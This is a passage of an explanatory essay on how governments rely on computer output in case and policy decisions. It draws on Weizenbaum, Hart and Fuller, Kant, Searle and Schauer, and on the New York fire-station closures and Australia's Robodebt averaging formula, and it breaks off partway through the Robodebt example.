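# Reliance on computer output in policy decisions and the loss of human judgement

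## What is the concern, and where does it come from?

Government offices use computers to calculate what people owe or are owed, rank cases by risk, forecast the effects of policies and, in the last few years, write. Very often a person still has to sign off the result. Suppose a program has recalculated a household's housing benefit and reduced it by £62 a month from March, and a benefits officer must sign the letter before it goes out. She has never met the household, has about forty more letters to get through that morning, and could not explain how the program reached £62. She can sign the letter, or hold it back and ask about the figure. For fifty years critics have worried about how officials make decisions like this one, and about how more senior officials use a computer's figures when they set the rules.

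Computer output means anything a program produces that people base a decision on. There are four kinds, and they go wrong in different ways. A fixed calculation applies a formula written in advance to the facts on file, as with the housing benefit. Anyone who has the formula and the file can redo it by hand. A statistical score uses the records of many other people to estimate how likely something is in this case, such as that a claim is fraudulent or that a prisoner will reoffend. Nobody can check a score of 7 out of 10 against one person's outcome, only against the outcomes of a few thousand people who scored 7. A simulation model projects a simplified economy or epidemic forward in time under stated assumptions, so that officials can compare what would follow from different policies. If the assumptions are wrong, the forecast will be too. Generated text is what a chatbot produces, as when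 American officials asked one to judge humanities grants. It comes in sentences, sometimes with a reason, so it looks much more like a colleague's advice than a score does.

Governments use computer output at three points. They can use it as evidence for a policy, as when a ministry asks for a model of an epidemic before it decides anything. They can use it to choose or draft the policy, as when officials rank several tax schedules with a simulation or have a chatbot write the first version of the guidance. And they can use it to settle or guide a case decision, which applies a policy to one person, grant or organisation, as the benefits officer's decisions do. A policy decision, by contrast, sets a rule or spends money for many people at once.

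The difference affects who notices a mistake. A household that loses £62 gets a letter and can complain, but nobody is told when a wrong assumption in a model has shaped the benefit rules for everybody. The distinction is also blurred, because whoever wrote the housing formula was making policy, even if the office thought of it as programming.

### Four claims

People who distrust the signature on the letter usually have several complaints at once. Each of them can be true while the others are false:

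- Officials accept computer output without examining it.
- Applying a rule to a case is not the same as understanding the case.
- When an official follows the output, responsibility for the decision gets lost.
- People who no longer have to judge become worse at judging.

One of the four claims can be true without the others, so they need different kinds of proof. An officer could carefully recheck every figure without asking whether the formula suits a household whose earner died in January. An agency could hold one named director liable for every letter while the staff below sign without reading. An officer who signs unread letters for thirty years might keep her judgement or lose most of it, and only a comparison over time could show which. Experiments and court files can show how often people accept wrong output. Whether following a rule ever amounts to understanding is mostly a question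 for philosophers, and who answers for a decision is largely a question for lawyers. None of the four claims implies that the official would have done better without the computer.

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Human oversight means that a person reviews the output and can change or reject it. Lawmakers like human oversight as a remedy for reliance on computer output, but automation bias is the obvious reason to doubt it, since the reviewer may be inclined to agree with the output before she reviews it.

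### Weizenbaum and his critics

The classic statement of the concern is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, with its best-known script, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's words into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how simple the program was. It scanned each sentence for keywords, then used rules attached to those keywords to take the sentence apart and build a reply. Weizenbaum had published an explanation of how it worked, but people still confided in it, and he concluded that a very short exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

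This evidence shows that people credit a simple program with understanding when it answers in their own language. It tells us little about officials, though, because these users were talking about their own lives and had no file to check the replies against.

The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computation that can ultimately be programmed, and choosing as a product of judgement that takes in things that can't be reduced to numbers, such as emotions. In the housing case, working out the £62 is deciding, while settling whether a household in mourning should lose the money this month is choosing.

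Weizenbaum was concerned about policymakers as well as programmers. He quoted the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who said that the makers of American policy in the Vietnam years "did not judge; they calculated". Arendt was describing a habit of mind that people can have without a machine. Weizenbaum also thought the pressure towards calculation existed before computers, but that computers had reinforced it.

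His most contested argument is that people ought not to give computers tasks such as judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. In a passage that Berry reproduces, he wrote that computers can make such decisions and that some of the answers may even be correct, but that the computer would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", took this for a prediction that computers would never be clever enough. He drafted a hostile review that listed what he took to be the book's main points. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum rejected most of the list, including the idea that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He argued instead that a computer gets its knowledge of the world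 through a history unlike any person's, so its intelligence, however great, remains alien to a certain range of human affairs. People should therefore not let computers make decisions in that range. Because this argument already accepts that computers may become highly intelligent, more capable programs do not refute it.

The argument depends most on its last step, which Weizenbaum supported mainly with the case of psychotherapy. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object, though he presented this as a belief others might disagree with.

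In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) denied that a different history must produce an alien mind. He pointed to deaf-blind people, who still develop views of the world much like everyone else's. The example is weaker than it looks, because those people are raised by other people. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg found only one argument in Weizenbaum's book persuasive, that human understanding requires a lifetime of being human and of having "shared love". The review he sent to the *New York Times* was otherwise harshly critical (Lederberg, 1976). He accused Weizenbaum of obscurantism about the brain and complained that it is hard to discuss any particular policy with someone who entirely rejects instrumental reason in human affairs.

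McCarthy's other objection bears more directly on government. He wrote that when someone feeds wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, the assumptions are to blame, not rationality. His examples were the Defense Department and Meadows, who was on the team behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a simulation of world population and resources. This seems right, since a bad forecast is a reason to improve the model rather than give up on models. But someone has to find the bad assumption first, and McCarthy himself noted that it may be in the program, where it is harder to see than a wrong number in the data. Officials who accept the output without examining it won't find the assumption they need to correct.

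Other colleagues were more willing to look for useful points in the book. Kuipers (1976), writing at MIT's AI laboratory, argued in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* that it raised important concerns but obscured them with shrill accusations against AI researchers. Lederberg granted that policymakers ought to be more critical of the field than its enthusiasts had been twenty years before. He added that nobody should trust a complex program because its designers were intelligent, since such a program is an experiment that only experience can validate.

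*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) came closest to describing the situation of the officer with the letter. Bruce Buchanan, who also worked on AI at Stanford, thought programs were more dangerous in the hands of poor managers. He thought a competent manager understands the basis of the output and is able and willing to override it. This is an early and demanding description of human oversight. The officer with forty letters does not know how the program reached £62 and has little time to find out.

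Weizenbaum never clearly defined which tasks computers should not do. McCarthy asked him how a graduate student was to know whether his research was "obscene", Weizenbaum's word for some projects. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls that Weizenbaum later offered computer scientists a minimal rule: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". McCarthy had said much the same in his review. The rule doesn't settle whether computers should calculate housing benefit, because that is a task people ought to do.

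### The 1977 report from British Columbia

A year after the book appeared, Mowshowitz (1977) moved the argument from the single decision to the organisation around it. In *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, he argued that computer systems help to turn policy issues into questions of technique, so that officials analyse means and stop discussing ends. He gave the text as a public lecture at a symposium in New Paltz, New York, in March 1977, before the computer science department of the University of British Columbia issued it as a technical report.

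Mowshowitz began with the economist Herbert Simon's model of management, which divides a decision into intelligence (noticing that something needs a decision), design (working out the options) and choice. The model makes the manager resemble a scientist, who observes, forms hypotheses and keeps the best-supported one. He thought the two differed in purpose, because the ideal scientist wants the truth while the manager wants whatever knowledge advances the organisation's goals. Once people treat the manager's work as a kind of science, they take the goals as given, lose sight of them, and argue only about whether the method was rational.

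Welfare was his main example. Welfare programmes cost a great deal and produce mountains of records, so administrators who want reform bring in computers. Because computers are very good at tracking transactions, the reform turns into fraud control and standard reporting forms, although nobody ever established that welfare needed those most. He cited Ida Hoos, who had studied a failed attempt in California in the 1960s to apply systems analysis to welfare. In his account of her findings, the analysts knew little about the problem and modelled the administration's information needs on what computer systems could do, rather than on what welfare was for. This is a single, failed case, but it does document a policy question being turned into a technical one. The worry lasted. Monberg (2006), in *Conceptions of the Social that Stand Behind Artificial Intelligence Decision Making*, quotes Jacques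 Berleur, who in 1990 feared a culture in which "policy has no meaning anymore" because clarified criteria and ranked alternatives had taken its place.

Mowshowitz saw a similar narrowing in what officials accept as evidence. Information has to fit a record format before it can move up a hierarchy, and some observations never will. He gave the example of Edward Peeples, a medical sociologist who had collected anecdotes suggesting that thousands of poor Americans relied on pet food for much of their diet. Peeples rejected the call for a national survey because he thought hardly anyone would volunteer that they ate pet food. His objection was reasonable, but it leaves the figure of "thousands" unsupported, and a ministry budgeting for the problem would be right to want firmer evidence.

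The lecture also contains early versions of the claims about responsibility and the decline of judgement. When an organisation splits its work among specialised units, each unit keeps a technical duty that may end up inside a program. Moral responsibility does not divide in the same way, and people in the middle can no longer connect what they do with how the whole organisation affects people. Mowshowitz wrote that responsibility is then "everywhere and nowhere". He compared judgement to a motor skill, which needs exercise. If people have few occasions for moral judgement, the ability "may atrophy", though he added that managers at the top, who have many such occasions, can go wrong through isolation.

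Mowshowitz disagreed with Weizenbaum about the cause. He regarded the computer as the latest instrument of bureaucracy. Terry Winograd, another computer scientist, later took the idea the other way and compared AI itself to a bureaucracy. If Mowshowitz is right, keeping certain tasks away from computers would change little, because an office can mechanise judgement with paper forms and checklists. He thought better design would not help either, and called the hope for it a delusion. This is the boldest claim in the lecture, and he gave little support for it. He even conceded that well-designed systems might cut paperwork and give clients a better chance of receiving the benefits they were eligible for, but insisted that the long-term effects would be harmful.

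He based the claim that managers lose autonomy on studies of companies. By his summary, these showed that middle managers had more routine work and tighter controls, though he gave no figures. He admitted that he had no comparable evidence on caseworkers. He thought hard data would arrive only when it was too late to do much, so he called for "informed speculation" in the meantime. He speculated that computer records would make the caseworker a "data gathering policeman", with more clients and as little contact with them as possible.

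## How does following a rule differ from making sense of a case?

If Mowshowitz was right that an office can mechanise judgement with paper forms, the problem is rule-following, not computers as such. Rule-following means applying a fixed procedure to stated features of a case to reach a result, without asking what the rule is for. Contextual sense-making means working out what the facts and words mean in a particular situation, including whether the rule fits it. A semantic judgement is a decision that rests on contextual sense-making and for which the person making it can give reasons. Critics say that rule-following, however elaborate, never amounts to semantic judgement. Philosophers and lawyers were arguing about this long before computers existed.

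### Two claims filed one day late

Suppose claims for a benefit are due by 31 March, and two arrive on 1 April. One is from a man who forgot, and the other is from a woman who was in hospital from 20 March to 1 April. The program records the filing date, the applicant's income and the size of the household, and the two claims match on all three. Most people would say the office should refuse his claim and accept hers.

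The program can't do that. If x stands for the recorded features of a claim, a rule is a function f that gives one outcome, f(x), for each x. His claim and hers have the same x, so they get the same outcome, which is wrong for one of them. This is true however complicated f is. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the program accepts such claims with probability p, it wrongly accepts his with probability p and wrongly refuses hers with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of errors is one whatever p is. If 1,000 late claims share this x and 80 of them deserve acceptance, a function of x makes the fewest errors, 80, by refusing them all.

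This proof is about what the record contains, so it applies to people too. An officer who sees only x cannot tell the claims apart either. She does better than the program only if she can learn something that is not in x, for instance by phoning the woman, and the office lets her use it.

The obvious fix is to add a box for hospital stays and excuse late claims where it is ticked. That separates the two claims. Then a third claim arrives from a father who spent the last week of March beside his daughter's hospital bed. He was not a patient, so his box is empty and his record matches the forgetful man's. The programmer adds a box for carers, but the next claim is late because the claimant's flat flooded. The hospital exception also excuses claims it was not meant to cover, such as one from a man who spent two hours in hospital for a planned scan but was late only because he forgot the deadline.

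A defender of programs can correctly answer that if the right outcome depends on the facts at all, some function of all the facts must give it. But to write that function in advance, somebody would first have to judge every case that could come up. In practice, an office with a fixed list of features keeps meeting cases that match on every listed feature but should have different outcomes. How often this happens depends on the policy. A bus pass for everyone over 66 will produce very few such cases.

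### Aristotle's ruler and Hart's park

The oldest account of the problem is in Aristotle's *Of equity*, a chapter of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. Lawgivers have to make general rules even where no general rule is always right, so they lay down what holds for most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. Aristotle attributed this defect to the subject matter, not to the law or the lawgiver. Equity, in his sense, corrects the law where its generality makes it fail, and the person applying the law should decide as the lawgiver would have if present. He compared such a decision to the lead ruler that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

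The remedy gives the official less freedom than the image of a bending ruler suggests, because she must follow the lawgiver's purpose rather than her own sympathies. It can also lead to an unwelcome decision. A legislature that set the deadline to save money might have told the officer to refuse the hospital patient.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a difficulty in general words related to the one Aristotle found in general laws. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with it, and that around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Nobody can deduce the answer in these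 cases, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether a toy car, for example, is a vehicle for the purpose of the rule.

Hart also described how a judge goes wrong by acting mechanically. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself) and treats them as the test in every context. An electric toy car then counts as a vehicle and a bicycle does not, whatever the purpose of the rule. Hart pointed out that logic does not determine how to classify a particular thing, so people are wrong to call this an excess of logic. The judge has made a choice without noticing it. A programmer who turns "vehicle" or "in hospital" into data fields has to make much the same kind of choice, and makes it for every future case at once.

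Bix (1991) traces Hart's idea back to the philosophers Friedrich Waismann and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* discusses Waismann's version, which is that we limit a concept only in some directions, so an unforeseen case can always leave us unsure whether it applies. Waismann used far-fetched examples, such as a gigantic cat. Benefit offices face more ordinary ones, such as whether a patient is "in hospital" when the hospital treats her in her own bedroom, with nurses visiting twice a day.

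Hart's account still leaves programs plenty to do, since they could handle the core and pass the penumbra to a person. Lon Fuller of Harvard attacked this division. According to Schauer (2008), Hart had made only an almost offhand remark about clear cases, and Fuller took him to be saying that the ordinary meaning of single words settles them. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the rule would keep out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal in the park.

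Fuller's other example is closer to benefits work. A law imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police bring in two people. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., sitting upright and gently snoring. The other is a man who had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the law makes the passenger guilty and the other man innocent. Fuller plainly thought a judge could decide the other way round without being unfaithful to the law. He argued that when a case looks easy, it is because we already see what the rule is aiming at. Nobody worries about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac under the park rule, because any likely purpose of that rule excludes both.

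The truck is still a vehicle in plain English, so a defender of Hart can resist part of this argument by saying that the park authority should make an exception for it rather than pretend the word doesn't cover it. But the disagreement matters for anyone who wants a program to decide the easy cases. If Hart is right, the wording of a rule will usually identify them. On Fuller's view, a case can match the wording perfectly and still be hard, so a program that sorts by wording will treat some hard cases as easy.

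An official can attend to a policy's purpose and make excellent sense of a case, but still make a bad decision because the policy is one that nobody should carry out. Hart gave the example of Nazi courts, where a judge might choose a sentence intelligently rather than mechanically, with the regime's aims in view, to terrorise the public.

### Rules for applying rules

An office might try to solve the problem with guidance that tells officers when the deadline rule applies. Immanuel Kant explained in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) why rules alone cannot settle this. To use the guidance, an officer must recognise that this case falls under it. If she needs a rule for that, she needs another for applying that one, and so on without end. At some point she must see, without a rule, that the case fits. Kant called this ability judgement. *Kant's conception of reflective judgment* quotes a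 translation in which he describes it as a "peculiar talent which can be practiced only, and cannot be taught". A physician or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them, because he lacks either the talent or enough practice with real cases.

The same commentary notes that Kant limited the point to general logic. He thought philosophy could specify in advance how a few basic concepts, such as cause, apply to experience, but "good reason for filing late" is not one of those concepts.

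Kant's regress argument shows that written guidance can never replace judgement completely, but not that only people can end the regress. A computer ends it too, because its circuits carry out an instruction without looking up a further instruction on how to do so. The computer may classify a case badly, but so may an officer who classifies it without consulting a rule. The argument therefore proves less against programs than people sometimes think.

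Wittgenstein raised a different difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher tells him this is wrong, he insists that he is going on in the same way. His numbers up to 1,000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". Any finite list of examples fits infinitely many rules, and explaining the rule in words does not help if the pupil can misread the words too.

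Wittgenstein thought there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what people do. We learn a practice with others, who correct us until we apply the rule as they do. An officer learns what her office means by "in hospital" largely in this way. Wittgenstein used "following a rule" to cover more than a program's fixed procedure, and in his account even simple rule-following depends on shared habits. His account also applies to an office that trains a program on 10,000 old decisions. Those decisions do not determine the answer in the next unfamiliar case, and the program may decide it in a way that no officer would have recognised as consistent with them.

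### Officials and programs at the edge of a rule

Political scientists found a great deal of this work in the offices they studied. The standard account is by the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public "street-level bureaucrats" and argued that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy. Zacka (2018), who spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States, found that the directives reaching such workers are often vague and conflicting. This leaves them considerable discretion, meaning the room the law leaves an official to choose between outcomes.

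*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) uses Lipsky's work to explain why programs that make decisions about people produce such odd mistakes. A policy is like a line between cases to accept and cases to refuse. When officials meet a new kind of case, they can think about what the policy is for and redraw the line before they decide. A trained program places the case on one side of its existing line, perhaps with great confidence, and the line moves only if somebody later reports an error and retrains the program. In the late-claims office, the officer can extend the hospital exception to the father while his claim is on her desk. The program refuses him, and he has to appeal before anyone considers whether the exception should cover carers.

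Their clearest example comes from Facebook, which banned nudity and faced protests in 2008 from mothers whose breastfeeding photographs it had taken down. The company allowed breastfeeding, and its moderators then had to decide whether the exception covered a baby who was not feeding, an older child, an adult or an animal. They argued about each kind of case and worked out a reason as they went. A program trained to detect nudity removes a picture or leaves it up according to its training, without any such argument.

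YouTube's program for deciding which videos could carry advertising withheld income from videos with the word "transgender" in the title, and restored it when the creators removed only that word. According to Alkhatib and Bernstein, more training data would help less than one might think, because unusual people are often unusual in several ways at once. Ten times as much data might add only one more example of a particular rare combination.

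These examples are illustrations, not measurements, and most come from private platforms. The Facebook comparison is also a little unfair to the program, because it compares moderators debating a policy with a machine applying one. A moderator working through a queue of pictures has little time to reflect on what nudity rules are for. The theory establishes what an official is able to do, but not whether she does it when she has forty letters on her desk. The paper that presents the theory admits that street-level officials have been "agents of immense prejudice and discrimination", and that it assumes programs will continue to need feedback or retraining before they can change.

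Officials may have little discretion even without a program. *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* points out that American social services do not usually let front-line staff decide at will whom to help. A program that ranks homeless people by need often replaces another method of setting priorities, such as a list of categories. If the program were removed, the father with the sick daughter might have to fill in a paper form that has no box for his situation.

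### Programs that learn and programs that read

A person writes out a formula, whereas a learning procedure produces a statistical model's function by adjusting it until it fits the outcomes of past cases. The model is still a function of x, so if the record omits hospital stays, the forgetful man and the patient get the same score. If the record has more features, the model may use one as a proxy for hospital stays. Older people spend more time in hospital, so a model given applicants' ages might learn to score older ones more leniently. It would then favour an old man who forgot over a young woman who was in hospital.

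Language models, the programs behind chatbots, change the example much more. They learn from huge quantities of text to produce more of it. Suppose the woman's claim came with a note that she had been on a ward until that morning. The older program could not take the note as input. A language model can read it, so x becomes everything in the file and is no longer the same for the two claims. The model can also read the father's letter and point out, without any rule about carers, that his reason resembles the patient's.

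This answers much of the old objection. Programmers no longer need to list every relevant feature in advance or reduce "vehicle" to three fixed tests. The timing argument is also weaker. Alkhatib and Bernstein thought programs might one day do an official's job if they could reflect, before deciding, on what is new about a case and what the decision would imply. A language model can at least write out such reflections before it answers, though it may not recognise that a case is new. An officer who excused the father will probably remember him when the next carer makes a claim, but the model will retain nothing from his case unless somebody saves the answer or retrains it.

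The proof about x still holds in a narrower form. If one applicant truthfully writes that she was in hospital and another copies her letter and lies, a model that sees only the text has no basis for treating them differently. Someone has to call the ward to check. A model with access to email could do that too, so this limitation depends on how the office sets up the work. The father who never thought to mention his daughter is in a worse position, because nobody knows there is anything to ask about.

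A language model that reads a whole letter can use context that a form with three fields leaves out, but it is less consistent. Its answer can change with the wording of the letter, and often varies between two runs on the same letter. With the form, how well people write doesn't affect the result. An office that uses a language model instead therefore loses some of the consistency it bought a program to get.

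### Does it matter whether the program understands?

Some philosophers would say that all this misses the real issue, which is that the model does not know what a hospital is. The best-known argument for that view is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English for handling Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program likewise has only symbols and rules for handling them by their shape. Searle concluded that syntax, the formal arrangement of symbols, is not enough for semantics, their meaning.

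One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and would still understand no Chinese. Others proposed giving the program cameras and a robot body, so that its symbols connect with things in the world. Searle said this would only feed more symbols into the room. Many philosophers find these answers too hasty. Someone who had memorised such a large rulebook might be running a process that understands Chinese, even if he could not report on it in English.

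In his 1982 essay *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, declined to define "understand" and attacked the idea that a word has one central meaning which a mind either holds or lacks. He suggested that knowing what three is means being able to count to it, match it against a standard set, see it as two and one, or see it as a square with a corner missing. When one method fails, a person switches to another. He discussed a 1965 program by Daniel Bobrow that sometimes solved algebra word problems correctly, using a couple of hundred facts about words and tricks such as reading "is" as "equals". Nothing in the program connected age with time. Minsky granted that most programs of his day lacked understanding, but he asked whether several hundred thousand tricks might capture meaning that several hundred could not.

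Language models have made his question look much better than it did in 1982. They have not refuted Searle, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. For the same reason, his argument gives no reason to expect mistakes. If the room were deciding late claims, it would treat the patient and the father exactly as a thoughtful Chinese-speaking officer would. Searle's argument therefore matters only to people who, like Weizenbaum, think that somebody should understand a decision as well as get it right.

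In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith tried to explain what else an official contributes by separating reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is the processing of representations. Computers are extremely good at it, and Smith did not look down on it. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world those representations describe and takes responsibility for getting it right. Suppose the file says the woman left hospital on 21 March and her letter says 1 April. A reckoning system can flag the mismatch if someone has set it up to do so. An official who exercises judgement is troubled by the mismatch, because a real woman either was or was not in hospital between those dates, and finds out which. Smith thought that existing systems did not judge, though he did not claim that no machine ever could. He feared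 that people impressed by reckoning would come to expect nothing more from one another.

His distinction only partly matches the one between people and machines. The officer who signs forty letters unread is reckoning at best. And if a program checked its records against the world whenever it mattered, it would be hard to say what test could show that it lacked commitment. Language models have weakened the claim that programs cannot handle context. The better argument for keeping a person is now that her position lets her decide which of the deadline's purposes should prevail, and lets the claimant hold her to her reasons. A model can also produce reasons, sometimes better written than hers, but it holds no office and has not promised anyone anything.

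### The case for keeping to the rule

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) argues that the wrong results a rule produces, treated so far as defects, are often worth accepting. On his account, a rule is a generalisation that officials follow even when it serves its purpose badly in a particular case. It will cover some cases that it shouldn't and miss others that it should cover. Officials who drop the rule whenever they think it gives the wrong answer are judging each case for themselves, and the rule has no effect on their decisions. A rule should therefore be compared with what real officials would do without it, including the errors they would make.

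Of the 1,000 late claims discussed earlier, 80 deserve acceptance, so the strict deadline makes 80 errors. Suppose officers with discretion recognise 70 of the 80 good excuses but also accept a share e of the 920 bad ones. They make 10 + 920e errors, which is fewer than 80 only if e is below about 7.6 per cent, or roughly one undeserving applicant in thirteen. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious. If wrongly refusing a patient is five times as bad as wrongly excusing a forgetful man, discretion does less harm until e reaches 38 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the better choice depends on how accurately officers judge excuses and how serious each kind of error is. Only measured comparisons of officials and programs can supply real figures.

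Rules also have value that such a count leaves out. Someone who knows the deadline can plan around it without guessing at an officer's mood. Hart mentioned a related reason for reading criminal laws literally. He said it may be fairer to use the meaning an ordinary person would think of first, even if other values suffer. Fuller's truck complicates this, since most people would be surprised to learn that a ban on vehicles keeps out a war memorial. Literal reading makes decisions predictable only if people expect it from officials.

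Equal treatment is a more complicated benefit. Under a strict deadline, two forgetful men get the same answer even if one officer is kind and the other is not. But the hospital patient gets that answer too, which is why Schauer himself was wary of resting the case for rules on equality. A rule can also be equally wrong for everyone it applies to, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income.

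Rules protect people from arbitrary officials, which seems to me the consideration most important to a claimant, though a program provides less of this protection than it appears to. Under a rule, an officer cannot invent a deadline for a claimant she dislikes or quietly waive one for her friends. But when a program applies the deadline, some of her discretion passes to the engineers who built the program, a shift Alkhatib and Bernstein also note. The claimant has never met these engineers and may not know that they chose anything.

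Many laws compromise by setting a deadline and letting officials excuse anyone with "good cause" for missing it. Officials then use their judgement in unusual cases and apply the rule to the rest. But someone has to notice which cases are unusual, and an office that waits for people to ask may miss those who don't. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite research which found that women ask for exceptions less often than men, so even an officer who grants every reasonable request can end up favouring men.

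## What happens when a formula decides?

Noticing that a formula gets cases wrong does not help unless someone with the power to change the result changes it. In New York in the 1970s, the Netherlands from 2005 and Australia from 2015, governments relied on formulas for years while people inside and outside government objected to the results. New York used simulation models, Australia used a fixed calculation, and the Netherlands used a statistical score, among other things. The same questions apply to all three cases: what the policy was for, what the formula measured instead, who could have noticed the difference, and what ended the formula's use.

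### Fire stations in New York

In 1968 the New York City Fire Department, facing a steep rise in demand, began a joint project with the New York City-RAND Institute, an offshoot of the Californian research organisation RAND. The department wanted to use the fire companies it could afford, each a crew with an engine or ladder truck, to prevent deaths and damage. The Institute's models instead measured response time, which is how long a company takes to reach a fire.

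The UFOA, the union of the city's fire officers, has quoted a 1975 article in which the modellers presumed that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". A mayor can learn from such a model that closing one station would add 20 seconds to the average response time and closing another would add 40. But without knowing the size of the effects, the mayor can't tell how many people would die because of the delay, or whether the saving is worth making.

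According to the journalist Joe Flood, in an extract posted as *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, the department first listed the companies that went on the fewest runs and whose closure would add least to predicted response time. It then sent the list to senior chiefs and borough commanders, who knew things the data left out, such as that a company stood near a large hospital or natural gas tanks. The department took such companies off the list but replaced each with a less vital one. On this account, the chiefs' expert oversight corrected real mistakes and could change which companies closed, but it did not reduce the number of closures.

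Choosing closures by the smallest increase in response time also tends to select districts where stations stand close together, and a city usually builds them close together where it expects many fires. The average distance to the nearest free company grows roughly with the square root of the area per free company. Suppose a district has 16 companies and loses one. If the rest are all in their stations, the average distance rises by about 3 per cent. If ten of the 16 are already out at fires, the closure leaves five free instead of six, and the distance rises by almost 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a closure that appears to have little effect on average can have a much larger one on a night with many fires. The Institute had also built a simulation of alarms and dispatches, so its researchers had a way to study such nights.

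*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, the modellers' own account, reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious. There is a good argument for sending fewer, because a company that stays behind is free for the next fire.

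A later study also gives the modellers' presumption some support. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) compared damage with the distance the first company had travelled, using 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970. The researchers estimated that between 3 and 7 per cent of fires had already destroyed more than 15 per cent of the building's contents when the department dispatched a company. In the great majority of fires, then, a fast response could still save something, which makes response time a reasonable thing to measure. The fires in the study burned before the first closures, but the study came out about five years after them.

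Looking back at the field, Green and Kolesar counted emergency response among the successes of management science and noted that public services had used a large fraction of the models, particularly in New York. This shows that officials trusted the models, but not that fewer people died as a result.

Critics think many more people suffered. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, the epidemiologists Wallace and Wallace (2017) attribute the fires that destroyed much of the South Bronx largely to cuts that the Institute and the federal housing department recommended between 1969 and 1976. They obtained the Institute's fire reports in 1973, thought the science very poor and started to campaign against the closures. Flood made a similar case in *The Fires*. In its description of the book, Penguin Random House states that the fires displaced more than 600,000 people and attributes all of this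 to the withdrawal of fire protection from the poorest neighbourhoods on the basis of RAND's models.

*The Fires Next Time*, a review of Flood's book in New Politics, mentions a South Bronx neighbourhood that had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. The destruction is clear, but it is much harder to say how much of it the closures caused. Demand on the fire service was rising steeply before the first closures, and the six companies that the city disbanded in 1972 were less than 2 per cent of the total. The critics can reply that the city made further cuts, and that losing one company can matter a great deal to the streets around it. Even so, this evidence does not support the claim that the closures caused all of the destruction.

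The New Politics review instead blames city officials, who it says had advocated abandoning whole neighbourhoods and then closed fire stations in Black and Latino areas that were burning. If that is right, the models mainly gave officials a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do, rather than misleading them. People still argue about the New York case partly because it had no legal rulings like those that ended the Australian and Dutch schemes. The recommendations continued for three years after the Wallaces, who object to them, first read the reports.

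### Robodebt

Australia's income support benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The government suspected that some recipients were under-reporting their wages and wanted to recover the overpayments, but the tax office held only annual totals. From 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, therefore used a formula that replaced a person's actual fortnightly earnings with their annual earnings divided by 26.

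Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on a benefit of A$600. She correctly reports that she has no earnings while on the benefit. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. In this simplified version of the rules, the first A$150 of income makes no difference, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 60 cents. The formula therefore reduces her benefit by

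0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights that comes to a debt of A$6,630. She owes nothing.

Now suppose she had cheated, by working for one extra fortnight at A$2,000 while on the benefit and hiding it. She would really owe A$600, her whole benefit for that fortnight. Her annual pay would be A$28,000, an average of about A$1,077 a fortnight, and the formula would give a debt of A$7,230. The formula gives a cheat and an honest claimant similar debts, and both are far too high. It works for somebody who earns the same amount all year, but many people on these benefits earn very different amounts from one fortnight to the next.

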